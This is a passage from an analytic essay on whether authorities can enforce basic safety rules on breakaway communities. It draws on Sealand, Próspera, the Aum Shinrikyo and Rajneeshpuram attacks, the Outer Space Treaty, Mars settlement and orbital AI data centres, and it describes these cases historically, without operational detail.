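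Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 miles in 1987, which in its view settled Sealand's status. No government recognises Sealand, and a German court held in 1978 that a platform on pillars could not be a state's territory. Bates's supporters argue that a German diplomat recognised Sealand that year by coming to negotiate over a hostage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, one of a series of posts by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, calls this "gotcha" recognition, because the governments concerned say they did not intend to recognise Sealand.

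In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs moved onto the platform and started HavenCo. They planned to rent servers to people whose material was unwelcome elsewhere, and to ignore other countries' orders to take it down. They had left the Caribbean island of Anguilla partly because they worried about the law there. HavenCo banned a few things itself, including child pornography and spam.

HavenCo, the data haven on the sea platform Sealand, had escaped the risk that a court would send officers to seize its machines, but it still relied on the outside world for most other things. Its data reached shore over other companies' links, and its fuel, food and staff came by boat or helicopter. When a generator caught fire in 2006, a British rescue helicopter took the injured caretaker to hospital. Customers had to be able to pay, and their own businesses usually had owners and bank accounts in ordinary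 countries.

Britain never used any of this against the company. HavenCo attracted only about a dozen customers, mostly gambling sites, because conventional data centres were cheaper and faster and few people needed that much protection. Ryan Lackey, the last founder still on the platform, wanted to stream films without the studios' permission, but the Bates family refused because they did not want to provoke larger countries. Relations broke down in 2002, Lackey left, and the family took over the business, which disappeared from the internet some years later. Lackey could not appeal to an independent court, because the only law on Sealand was whatever the family decided.

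Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law. It needed international law to protect Sealand from Britain, and Sealand's law to protect the company from Sealand. Both existed mainly on paper, without the judges, officials and habits of obedience that make law work. Anyone who leaves a state to escape its power still needs something to restrain the people they will live among. The 5,000 would probably manage this better than HavenCo, since they would elect their own government, but a minority among them might want an outside court to appeal to.

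HavenCo is a weak test of enforcement because nobody tried very hard to shut it down. Elsewhere, governments and companies have acted against online businesses by blocking payments, without touching their servers. In 2006 the United States forbade banks and card companies to handle payments for unlawful internet gambling. Shares in PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company that earned most of its money from American players, lost more than half their value in a day. In 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks after it began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. That episode should worry liberals as much as it reassures people concerned with security, because a few companies cut off a publisher without a court order or a conviction.

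### Próspera and the state that invited it

Investors in Honduras instead settled on land that a state already governed and asked it to give up some of its powers. The economist Paul Romer had proposed charter cities, new cities with their own laws and administration, as a way for poor countries to attract investment. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile account, describes how the idea became law. Congress approved a first version in 2011, and critics filed more than fifty legal challenges. In October 2012 the Supreme Court struck it down for violating national sovereignty, among other things. Two months later Congress removed the four judges who had led the opposition, and in January 2013 it amended the constitution to create very similar zones, now called ZEDEs after their Spanish initials.

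A ZEDE could have its own taxes, business regulations and courts. Honduras kept control of defence, foreign relations, elections and passports, and was to receive 12 percent of each zone's tax revenue. The first zone, Próspera, opened on the Caribbean island of Roatán in 2020. Venture capital funds associated with Peter Thiel and Sam Altman helped pay for it.

Companies in Próspera that carry insurance can follow the regulations of any country on an approved list or propose their own. These rules have appealed to medical entrepreneurs. Minicircle, an American company, has offered customers there a gene therapy that is intended to build muscle and that US regulators have not approved. In 2024, hundreds of people interested in life extension gathered in the zone for two months. Larger firms have come too. In July 2026, Próspera announced a biotechnology collaboration with a subsidiary of the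 German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

These treatments could injure the people who buy them, but they do not spread from person to person, so they do not break the minimum rules. Supporters can reasonably argue that adults should be free to take such risks and that everyone may learn from the results. That argument would not extend to a laboratory that altered dangerous viruses. Insurance can compensate a few hundred patients but could not cover the losses from a pandemic, so a zone that relied on it could not adequately regulate that research.

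Xiomara Castro won the presidency after promising to abolish the zones, and in April 2022 Congress voted to repeal the zone law and remove the ZEDEs from the constitution. The constitutional change needed a second vote, which never took place. Próspera kept operating. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits* (2025) contends that Honduras promised investors 50 years of legal stability and that the Supreme Court upheld the zone law in 2014.

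In September 2024 the court ruled the other way and found the whole regime unconstitutional. According to *Próspera* (Pineda, 2026), the court held that the zones' autonomy affected essential parts of the country's territorial organisation, justice and economy. The zones' critics say that investors relied on a law that passed only after Congress had sacked the judges who stood in its way. The investors reply that Honduras invited them, took their money and then changed its mind.

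Meanwhile the company put pressure on the state by bringing a claim at the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), under a trade treaty between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024) puts the claim at close to $10.8 billion, about a third of Honduras's 2022 GDP. The article reports Honduras's first steps to leave ICSID, and the country left later that year. But the case continued, because ICSID's rules hold a state to any consent to arbitration it gave before leaving.

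Honduras also argued that the investors should have gone to its own courts first. Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* explains that the tribunal declined to dismiss the claim on that ground because it found that Honduras had given up this requirement in the treaty and that going to the local courts would have been futile. In January 2026, Honduras asked the tribunal to decide some of its objections to jurisdiction before the merits, and the company opposed the request, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026).

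The government changed again in January 2026. President Nasry Asfura, a conservative, signed the ICSID Convention in March, and Honduras became a member again in August. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) describes opposition from Indigenous and human rights groups, who said the system puts foreign capital ahead of their rights. In July the economic development minister signed an agreement with Próspera. Pineda writes in a critical editorial that the agreement recognises the zone as an intermediary with international investors. Pineda objects that Próspera would promote projects, including data centres, in places that include the territory of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people whom nobody had consulted.

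Other parts of the state remained hostile. In September Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor. Lopez (2026) reported in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* that the state's attorney, Dagoberto Aspra, thought the appointment had no basis in Honduran law. Quintero (2026) reported in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* that his office filed a criminal complaint days later against Próspera executives for treason and usurping public functions. Próspera responded by asking for talks. At the end of November 2026 it was still operating, and one part of the government was promoting it, even though the country's highest court had rejected its legal basis.

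Honduran police could have entered Próspera at any time during this dispute. Its protection came from the possible cost of losing the case and the government's hope of investment. Neither is reliable, and Próspera itself warns that anyone who relies on the zone's legal stability accepts the risk of loss.

An outside tribunal of this kind partly answers a question that Nozick and Alexander left open, which is who could make an authority keep its promise to a community. The tribunal can't send soldiers, but it can make breaking the promise expensive. That would help the floating city if a later authority disliked the residents' religion. But it would be dangerous if the authority hesitated to inspect a suspicious laboratory because it might owe a third of its budget in damages. A guarantee could avoid this by excluding measures taken to enforce the minimum rules, though the two sides would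 then argue over which measures those were.

### Network states and freedom cities

Most newer projects look for a host country. Balaji Srinivasan, an American investor, set out the best-known plan in *The Network State* (2022). An online community with strong shared values would learn to act together, then buy land in many countries, and finally seek diplomatic recognition. In 2024 he opened the Network School in Forest City, a half-empty development in Malaysia near Singapore, where people interested in the idea live and study together. They need Malaysian visas and must obey Malaysian law.

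No single government could close a community scattered over many countries, but each plot of its land would remain under the law of the country around it. If members kept most of their money and their leaders in one country, that country would have far more influence over the community than the others. Diplomatic recognition would make the community less vulnerable, but existing states have little reason to grant it to a group that could not resist them.

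In 2023, Donald Trump proposed a contest for the right to build up to ten "freedom cities" on US federal land. Supporters have since suggested exempting such cities from some federal rules on medicines, nuclear power and the environment. The United States could reverse these exemptions, since the cities would be within its borders. A smaller country that objected to what one of them was doing would have much less influence, because it would have to persuade Washington.

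Honduras has also attracted imitators. Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026) reports that the company New Land LLC has promoted a technology park in La Mosquitia, a remote eastern region. Indigenous leaders complained that nobody had consulted them and compared the plan to the ZEDEs. Like the Garífuna, they already lived on land that others wanted to use for a new start. Seastead founders chose the sea partly to avoid this problem, and settlers on Mars would not face it.

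### Why dependence usually mattered more than force

Governments used force to end Rose Island, Minerva and the cabin off Phuket, all of them tiny. They closed far more pirate radio stations by cutting off support from shore than by boarding them, and HavenCo might not have lasted a month if Britain had cut its connection to the shore. This kind of pressure takes few resources, applies to people at home whom the police can easily find, and doesn't require deciding whether the enclave is a state.

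Whether a project survived depended largely on how useful it was to the host state. Panama, Malaysia and Honduras under Asfura had reasons to welcome projects that brought in money. Sealand was not useful to anyone, but removing an armed family from the platform would have brought Britain bad publicity for almost no benefit.

| Means of pressure | Where states or companies used it | What could weaken it |
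|---|---|---|
| Supplies | Pirate radio | Machines that make nearly everything locally |
| Banks and payments | Online gambling; WikiLeaks | Little need to trade with outsiders |
| Staff | British presenters; Próspera's executives | AI that does the work |
| Home-country law | British subjects at sea | Residents born in the colony, with no other citizenship or property |
| The host's own law | Próspera | A treaty guarantee or a powerful sponsor |
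| Force | Rose Island, Minerva, Phuket | Strong defences, or a sponsor willing to fight |

Most of this pressure works slowly. In the earlier example of a forbidden weapon, investigators have five months left once they identify its makers. Radio Caroline held out for more than six months after the 1967 Act, so an embargo that strong would have failed to stop the weapon in time. Cutting off supplies suits activities that do a little harm every day, such as broadcasting, because stopping them late still prevents further harm. An authority needs a faster method to prevent a single irreversible act.

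Automated production would make embargoes slower still. The floating city might grow its own food, synthesise its medicines and print spare parts, and a few years' stock of everything else would last longer than most governments would maintain an embargo. Computer chips would probably be the last thing it had to import, because the factories that make advanced ones are among the most complicated in the world. But chips last for years, and refusing to sell new ones would not disable those the city already had. Withholding the weekly signatures that Buterin proposes for industrial AI chips would work much faster.

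AI could also remove a colony's dependence on people whom governments can pressure. A presenter on a pirate radio ship had family in Britain and hoped to go home, and a Próspera executive has to worry about prison in Honduras. AI systems that ran a colony's factories and hospitals would not have these vulnerabilities. However, if the colony rented those systems from a company abroad, the company could withdraw them within minutes. That would give the authority more power over the colony than any British minister had over Radio Caroline.

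The same technology would help the enforcers. Ships without crews could surround a floating city for years at little cost, and inspectors could search it without risking their lives. Automation weakens pressure that depends on shortages but makes direct intervention easier, so on Earth the authority might gain more than it loses. A settlement on Mars could become just as self-sufficient while being nine months from the nearest ship.

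A powerful sponsor can protect a breakaway colony from several kinds of pressure at once. Transnistria, which broke away from Moldova in a 1992 war, has survived with Russian troops and almost free Russian gas, so Moldova could neither retake it nor force it to give in by cutting off its energy. When the gas stopped in January 2025, homes lost their heating and most of the region's industry shut down, which showed that Russia had the leverage Moldova lacked. A sponsor might use such leverage well if it wanted to prevent a catastrophe. But if it hoped to benefit from forbidden research that it could deny knowing about, its protection would be more dangerous than the colony's independence.

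A breakaway community might still find sponsors in a world with one central authority, because that authority would presumably act for many governments with different interests. A government that gets cheap medicines from the floating city, for example, could delay an inspection or insist on more evidence. Similar divisions appeared within Honduras, where the economics ministry promoted Próspera while the state's attorney pursued its managers.

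An authority that foresaw this might keep every community dependent on it for something essential. That would make the minimum rules easier to enforce, but a community that depends on the authority for medicine would have to obey it on everything else too. Britain, for example, used its control over supplies to stop offshore radio stations from playing pop music.

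## Separatist communities that prepared mass violence

Most people who withdraw from society, including the founders of Sealand and Próspera, have mainly wanted governments to leave them alone, but members of a few separatist communities have planned to kill or injure large numbers of outsiders. The two groups that got furthest were Aum Shinrikyo in Japan and the followers of an Indian guru at Rajneeshpuram in Oregon. A third group, an armed white supremacist settlement in Arkansas, had stored poison for an attack on city water supplies when police surrounded it in 1985.

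### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the 1980s as a yoga school run by Shoko Asahara and became a religion that expected the end of the world. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* puts its peak membership at more than 10,000 in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere. A minority of members gave up their homes to live in its communes, including a large compound in a village near Mount Fuji. The group ran businesses, recruited scientists and organised itself into ministries like those of the Japanese government. Hughes's *Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, the Changing Nature of Terrorism* (1998) estimates its wealth at about $200 million, while the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts it at more than $1 billion.

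Members of Aum Shinrikyo killed people years before they used gas. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented worried parents of members, together with his wife and one-year-old son. In June 1994 they released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, beside a building where three judges were staying. The judges, who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group, survived but fell ill, which delayed the ruling. The attack eventually killed eight people. Police first suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home.

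On 20 March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Fourteen people died and more than 6,000 were injured, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*. Some official pages still give 13 deaths because the fourteenth victim, a woman left severely disabled by the attack, did not die until 2020. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that tens of thousands could have died if the group had made fewer mistakes.

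The group also owned a remote sheep station in Western Australia for about a year from 1993. Hughes writes that it tested sarin there, while Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, says only that it may have tested chemical weapons and looked for uranium. Two members pleaded guilty in Perth in September 1993 to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft, but the case did not lead the authorities to the weapons programme. Most of that programme was in Japan, so the group could probably have pursued it without the station, its most isolated property.

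### The four months before the raid

Japanese police had many warnings. From 1989, parents complained that the group was kidnapping and assaulting recruits. In June 1993, about 100 people complained of fumes from one of its buildings in Tokyo. The Independent reported after the subway attack that some residents had gone to hospital, but the police had been unable to search the building. In July 1994, police went to the gate of the Mount Fuji compound because of a strong smell nearby. Members refused to let them in, and the police did not pursue the matter.

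On 16 November 1994 a police laboratory reported a chemical trace of sarin in soil from beside Aum's compound. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) describes what followed, based on interviews with Takashi Kakimi, then head of criminal investigations at the National Police Agency. Nine days after the report, his bureau had a plan for 600 investigators to search the group's premises. In December senior officials discussed the plan for an hour and decided that a search was premature. By late February the plan involved about 3,000 investigators, and in mid-March the police effectively settled on 22 March for the search. The group attacked on 20 March. Its leaders had learned that a raid was coming and hoped to disrupt it, according to evidence obtained by the Senate staff.

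The police therefore had 124 days between the soil report and the attack, and the compound was about two hours' drive from Tokyo. They had detected the weapon and knew whose land it had come from, but they had not decided to enter the compound.

One common explanation for the police's delay is that Aum was a registered religion. A 1951 law gave such groups tax advantages and strong protection from official interference. Mullins, in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan*, traces this law to the government's suppression of religious groups in the 1930s and 1940s. The statute did not exempt anyone from criminal law, but critics think it made the police timid. Kakimi instead blames a lack of evidence for arrests and the late involvement of Tokyo's police force, which had the people and equipment for a large search. Hughes adds that the security agency responsible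 for subversive groups had spent decades watching Communists and had no section for religions. These explanations are compatible, since officials who know little about a religious group and expect a scandal if they are wrong will probably ask for more evidence than they would need to search a gang's warehouse.

### Rajneeshpuram

In 1981 followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a ranch of about 260 square kilometres in Oregon. The next year they incorporated part of it as a city, Rajneeshpuram, with its own mayor, council and police force. Oregon had in effect given the community some of the powers of a government. Rajneesh's followers also moved enough people into the neighbouring town of Antelope to take over its council. The state's attorney general soon challenged Rajneeshpuram, arguing that a religious organisation controlled it, and local opponents used land-use law to fight its growth.

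Since county officials had a say in these disputes, the group's leaders tried to win the county election of November 1984. They brought in several thousand homeless people from other cities as potential voters. A few leaders also secretly planned to make other voters too ill to vote, and tested the plan that autumn in The Dalles, the county's largest town.

The trial poisoning made 751 people ill. Nobody died, though a pregnant woman and her baby barely survived. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* traces most of the infections to 10 of the town's 36 restaurants. One victim was the county clerk, who had refused to register the new voters. Her refusal did more to defeat the election plan than any police investigation, and the group did not repeat the poisoning on election day.

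Many residents suspected the group at once, but investigators took a year to prove it. Health officials considered deliberate poisoning but thought it unlikely, partly because nobody had claimed responsibility. The state at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. In September 1985 Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, fled to Europe with several associates, and Rajneesh publicly accused them of the crime. Police then searched the ranch and found bacteria that matched the outbreak. Sheela and another leader pleaded guilty in 1986. The health investigators delayed publishing their full account until 1997, in the medical journal *JAMA*, because they were concerned about imitators.

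### What the groups gained from living apart

Distance gave both groups only part of their privacy. At Rajneeshpuram, the local police were followers of Rajneesh. Aum worked in a crowded part of Tokyo as well as near Mount Fuji, and officials hesitated to enter its buildings. Communal life also helped to finance both groups, since members worked for little or no pay and many gave their savings. But much of the money came from people who lived elsewhere, including donors and the customers of Aum's businesses.

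The main effect of separation was probably to make members more obedient. Asahara taught that killing someone could save that person's soul, and followers who had cut themselves off from their families seldom heard anyone disagree. Sheela controlled access to Rajneesh and had other residents' telephones tapped. Even so, most members took no part in the violence. In Oregon, perhaps a dozen people in a community of several thousand knew about the poisoning.

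The delay in detection is harder to attribute to separation. In Oregon, a closed laboratory hid the evidence, but the victims ate in ordinary restaurants, and health officials would have struggled to recognise a type of crime they had never seen even if the culprits had not lived apart.

Neither group had really left society. Aum bought supplies through front companies, recruited at universities and ran candidates for parliament. Aum's attacks, like the one in Oregon, were also meant to stop outside officials from interfering. If the floating city's 5,000 residents moved to Mars, they would have no county election to rig and few neighbours to sue them. Distance would therefore remove some motives for violence as well as some chances to detect it.

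The two histories also differ from the earlier example, in which people who already plan mass destruction leave in order to hide. Most followers joined for yoga, meditation or companionship, and the leaders turned to mass violence only after the communities had formed. A background check at departure would therefore have found little. A community's aims can evidently change within a few years, well before later generations take over.

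Many of the warnings about Aum came from members' relatives and people who had left. The group locked up members who tried to leave, and police who raided it after the subway attack found six former members confined. Protecting each person's right to leave an enclave therefore also protects outsiders, because people who leave can report what they saw.

### The peaceful majority

Almost none of the world's intentional communities has ever planned mass violence. These communities include the settlements of more than 400,000 Amish in North America, about 500 Hutterite colonies there with roughly 50,000 members, some 270 kibbutzim in Israel, and thousands of smaller communities around the world, such as ecovillages and monasteries.

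Governments have sometimes harmed separatist communities. During the First World War, the United States imprisoned Hutterites who refused military service. Two of them died, and most of the colonies moved to Canada. From the 1940s until 1973, Alberta restricted the land that Hutterites could buy, although they had threatened nobody.

The Amish and Hutterites are an imperfect comparison for future enclaves. Both groups are pacifist, and the Amish also limit the technology they use, as the homelands in Alexander's online game did. Their record is less useful for predicting how a group that left because it wanted more powerful AI would behave.

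Dividing the number of attacks by the number of communities gives only a rough rate. If 5,000 separatist communities existed in an average year over the past fifty years, and two of them carried out mass attacks, the rate would be two attacks in 250,000 community-years, or eight per million. With so few events, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one to 29 per million. The figure of 5,000 is also a guess. If only large groups with a single dominant leader are comparable, there might have been 500, which would make the rate ten times as high. Counting the Arkansas settlement, which prepared an attack but did not carry one out, would raise either rate by half.

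Neither attack came close to meeting Bostrom's definition of devastation, so the number of events used to estimate the hazard rate is zero. Zero events in 250,000 community-years would be unsurprising for any true rate up to about 12 per million community-years. Across that range, the cumulative-risk formula puts the chance of at least one such event among 10,000 communities over a century anywhere from zero to near certainty.

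Officials drew firmer conclusions from Aum. In July 1995 the US State Department's counterterrorism coordinator said that such attacks were now likely to happen again and again. According to Reader, the government spent heavily on preparing for them, while a few sceptics warned that conventional weapons remained the main threat. Since then, no private group is known to have injured as many people with chemical or biological weapons, and the worst terrorist attack of the following decade used hijacked aircraft.

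### Whether AI would have helped them

Aum's attempts to use biological weapons failed, even though it had money, trained scientists and years to work. AI might one day give such a group the skill it lacked. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helped beginners in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless versions of tasks involved in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models, with safety filters switched off, as well as the internet. The others had only the internet.

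Of the people with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people with AI tended to get further before they stopped. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range runs from 0.7 to 2.6. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

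The trial could have missed a substantial effect because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. A low individual success rate is also less reassuring when many people try. Nine of the 153 participants finished, so if thirty similar people worked independently, the chance that at least one would finish is about 84 percent. However, the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate exercises, so finishing was still far from making a weapon.

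The models in the trial are now old, so the results cannot be applied to current ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case, noting that newer systems designed for biology make fewer errors and that other tools can automate laboratory work. In a world with AGI, machines could presumably do all of the work, and a group might need neither scientists nor beginners.

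This would also remove many of the warning signs. Aum's programme needed recruits, large purchases and big buildings, and its fumes made the neighbours complain. Three people with a capable AI and a small automated laboratory would give the police much less to notice. The police could use AI too, to connect reports that separate forces had filed and forgotten, but this would only help if somebody had seen something and reported it.

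### Warning signs or routine inspection

After the attack, Japan tried both broad and narrow forms of oversight. In December 1995 parliament required all religious corporations to submit annual reports, including their accounts. Most religious groups objected that one exceptional case did not justify routine supervision of everyone. According to Mullins, many observers suspected that ruling-party politicians really wanted to weaken Soka Gakkai, a large Buddhist movement that supported the opposition. The new reports would probably not have exposed Aum, because it was unlikely to report its sarin.

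The security agency also asked to use a 1952 law against subversion, which would have banned Aum from recruiting, raising money or publishing its teachings. Critics suspected that the agency, which had lost much of its purpose with the end of the Cold War, was trying to justify its existence. An independent commission refused the request in 1997 because it saw too little evidence of future danger. In 1999 parliament passed a narrower law that allows surveillance of groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. The agency can inspect their premises, but it needs the commission's permission, which expires after three years unless renewed. In November 2026 the agency applied for a ninth renewal, covering three successor groups, according to Saitama Shimbun's *オウム真理教の観察処分更新請求*.

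Acting on warnings can also go badly wrong. In 1993 US agents raided the Branch Davidians, a religious group near Waco, Texas, on suspicion of having illegal weapons. Four agents and about 80 members of the group, including many children, died in the raid, the 51-day siege that followed and the fire that ended it. The Arkansas settlement was heavily armed too, but police surrounded it and negotiated, and its leader surrendered within days without a shot being fired. Waiting would have been much more dangerous if the residents had been able to release a deadly virus from inside.

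The cases support paying close attention to warning signs and giving police the power to act on them quickly with an independent body's approval. A search of Aum based on the soil report could have prevented the subway attack without inspections of every other religious community in Japan. The Oregon case offers weaker support, because tapped telephones and election fraud were reasons to investigate Rajneeshpuram's leaders but did not point to a poisoning.

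Neither case supports routinely inspecting people merely because they have withdrawn from society. An authority that feared a quieter group with better tools would have a stronger reason to inspect dangerous equipment, wherever it was. Inspectors would then visit a virus laboratory in the floating city as often as one in Rotterdam, and would never visit an Amish farm.

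## Settlements within the solar system

Dangerous equipment is much harder to inspect on another world. If the 5,000 moved to Mars, inspectors would take months to arrive, and the colonists could see them coming. The Moon is only about three days away, so an authority could police it much as a government polices a remote island. Asteroids would be harder to police because astronomers know of more than a million, many of which could house a small group. Telescopes might find the settlement by its heat, which would stand out against the cold of space, but they could not show what its laboratories were making.

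### How long a breach has to stay reversible

Suppose the central authority keeps its ships at home and responds only after somebody breaks a minimum rule. If the colony is at a distance *d*, the first sign of the breach takes *d*/*c* to arrive, where *c* is the speed of light. No technology can shorten this light delay. A ship with an average speed of *v* then takes *d*/*v* to get there. Even if the authority understands the signal and acts on it instantly, it can undo the breach only if

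time for which the breach stays reversible > *d*/*c* + *d*/*v*

Mars is at most about 400 million kilometres from Earth, so news from there takes up to 22 minutes to arrive. A fuel-saving crossing takes about nine months and can begin only when the planets are suitably placed, about every 26 months. If the news arrived just after a departure date, the authority's ship would not reach Mars for about 35 months. The weapon makers in the earlier example, with five months of work left, would finish about two and a half years before it arrived.

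| Place | Longest light delay | Crossing | Longest wait to depart | Breach must stay reversible for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.4 seconds | 3 days | Short | Less than a week |
| Mars | 22 minutes | 9 months | 26 months | Nearly 3 years |
| Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt | 33 minutes | 15 months | 15 months | About 2.5 years |
| A star ten light years away, with ships at half the speed of light | 10 years | 20 years | None | 30 years |

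Better engines would help enforcement a great deal within the solar system, since they could shorten the crossing and let ships leave outside the usual launch windows. They would help less with the distant star, because even a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would arrive twenty years after the breach.

The authority could act far sooner if it already controlled some equipment on Mars. News would reach Earth within 22 minutes, and an order could reach Mars within another 22. For example, the authority could withhold the weekly signatures that AI chips would need to keep working under Buterin's proposal. But colonists who made their own chips could design them to work without signatures.

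### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The authority would also need a legal right to send the ship or the order. Most of the existing law comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. More than 110 countries have signed it, including the United States, China and Russia.

Article II forbids states to appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means, so no government could annex Mars to police it. But the colonists would still be subject to law, much as ships are on seas that no state owns. Article VI makes each state responsible for the space activities of its private citizens and companies, which need its authorisation and "continuing supervision". Under article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its personnel, including on a celestial body. If the 5,000 flew to Mars in ships on the American registry,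 American law would still apply to them there.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty already covers part of one minimum rule by banning weapons of mass destruction in orbit and on celestial bodies. Member states can check compliance under Article XII, which opens all stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to their representatives on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. On Mars the notice requirement would make little difference, because even without notice colonists could see a ship from Earth months ahead and would have time to dismantle a laboratory.

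Gangale (2026), in *The Martian Federalist Series 7*, proposes that self-governing communities on Mars use article XII as the basis for visiting each other, so that none has to arm itself out of fear of what the others are building. Visits between neighbours would reduce the travel time to hours or days, but they would help only if Mars had several communities that did not cover for one another.

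The treaty creates no inspectorate or court, and article XVI lets any state withdraw on a year's written notice. The state does not have to give reasons, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them. A government that wanted to protect a colony's forbidden research could therefore withdraw in little more time than a ship takes to reach Mars.

Article VIII also fits the first colonists better than their descendants. It gives states jurisdiction over objects launched into space and their personnel, but mentions objects constructed on a celestial body only in its provision on ownership. A child born on Mars, in a house her parents built from local brick, does not clearly count as "personnel" of a launched object. Lawyers might find a way to include her, but her connection to any state on Earth would be weak.

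### Whether Mars is a "free planet"

The American terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, require customers to recognise Mars as "a free planet" where no government on Earth has authority. Disputes about service on Mars, or on the way there, are to be settled under principles of self-government that the settlers establish in good faith. Texas law applies to disputes about service on Earth or the Moon.

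In *No, Mars is not a free planet, no matter what SpaceX says*, the space lawyer Salmeri (2020) considers the clause void. He argues that a private contract cannot override the American government's duties under articles VI and VIII of the treaty, and that the treaty gives no grounds for treating Mars differently from the Moon. Phaup, in a University of Richmond law journal, agrees.

Ground Based Space Matters' *Is Mars a “Free Planet,” and May No Country Authorize Martian Activities?* defends most of the clause. It argues that Mars probably is free because no state may annex it. Article VI binds the United States as a country, but private Americans need permission only if Congress passes a law requiring it. Congress had passed no such law for activities on Mars. Britain and France, however, regulated all their citizens' activities in space, so the clause was wrong about them.

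Each side may be right about the law it discusses. The treaty can oblige the United States to supervise a colony even if no American statute yet requires the colonists to ask permission. Congress could pass such a statute at any time. The government also has to license the launch, so it can set conditions before anybody leaves. The clause matters little, because a contract between an internet company and its customers cannot bind a government that never agreed to it.

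People who want to settle Mars disagree in a similar way about the treaty as a whole. *What will politics look like on other planets?* (Boyle, 2026) contrasts two of them. Jacob Haqq-Misra, an astrobiologist who has written a book on Martian sovereignty, thinks Elon Musk could not rule a city that SpaceX built, because the treaty makes states responsible for private ventures. Robert Zubrin, president of the Mars Society, thinks the treaty's members gave up any right to interfere with settlers by signing it.

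The economist Salter (2026) is closer to Zubrin's position. In *How do we settle the final frontier?*, he argues that private settlements may fit the treaty better than government ones, because a privately owned community does not extend any state's sovereignty and because supervision under article VI is not the same as jurisdiction. That is a fair reading of article VI, but article VIII separately gives states jurisdiction over the ships they register and those ships' crews.

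According to *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* (Smith, 2026), a presidential proclamation of November 2026 declares space open to permanent settlement by Americans, but only in keeping with American law and the country's international obligations. The proclamation does not settle whether freedom to leave would undermine enforcement.

### Data centres in orbit

Nobody lives on Mars yet, so the nearest present case is a plan to put AI computers in Earth orbit. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) asks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator of satellite radio, to allow up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, run on sunlight and cool themselves by radiating heat into space. The FCC agreed in November 2026. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*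 (Szondy, 2026) reports that the satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres.

The million satellites are still only planned. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must have the first in orbit by November 2033 and the last by November 2040. If SpaceX waited until the 2033 deadline to start, it would have to launch about 390 a day for seven years. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* mentions continuing doubts about the plan's feasibility. Other companies' projects are much smaller. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and Google announced plans for two prototypes the same month.

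Suppose some of these satellites were training an ASI that the minimum rules forbid. A radio signal would reach them in a few milliseconds, so distance would hardly matter. SpaceX could switch them off, and the United States could order it to do so or withdraw its licence. Other countries would have much weaker options. They could not demand an inspection under article XII, which covers the Moon and other celestial bodies but not satellites in orbit. They could jam the signals. They could also shoot satellites down, as several countries have done to their own in tests, but the debris would endanger everyone's spacecraft, and destroying a million satellites would take almost two years even at one a minute.

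The satellites would be easy to find, unlike chips in a basement, because tracking stations can follow objects of that size. Breaking Defense (2026) also reports that new FCC rules require operators to share tracking data. Finding out what the satellites were computing would be much harder. The licence conditions that CircleID describes concern radio spectrum, interference and deadlines. Inspectors could do far more before launch, when an authority could also require manufacturers to build in a means of shutting the chips down.

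That opportunity would disappear if the satellites never passed through a factory on Earth. Salter notes that SpaceX's IPO filing describes factories on the Moon that would build satellites from lunar materials.

### From supplied outpost to independent settlement

An authority has the most control over a settlement at the beginning. NASA plans to spend about $20 billion over seven years on a base at the Moon's south pole, which Salter expects to be government-owned and staffed by government employees in rotation. Anyone who broke the rules could expect to lose their job and their place at the base. The staff would also depend on Earth for everything they needed, including transport home.

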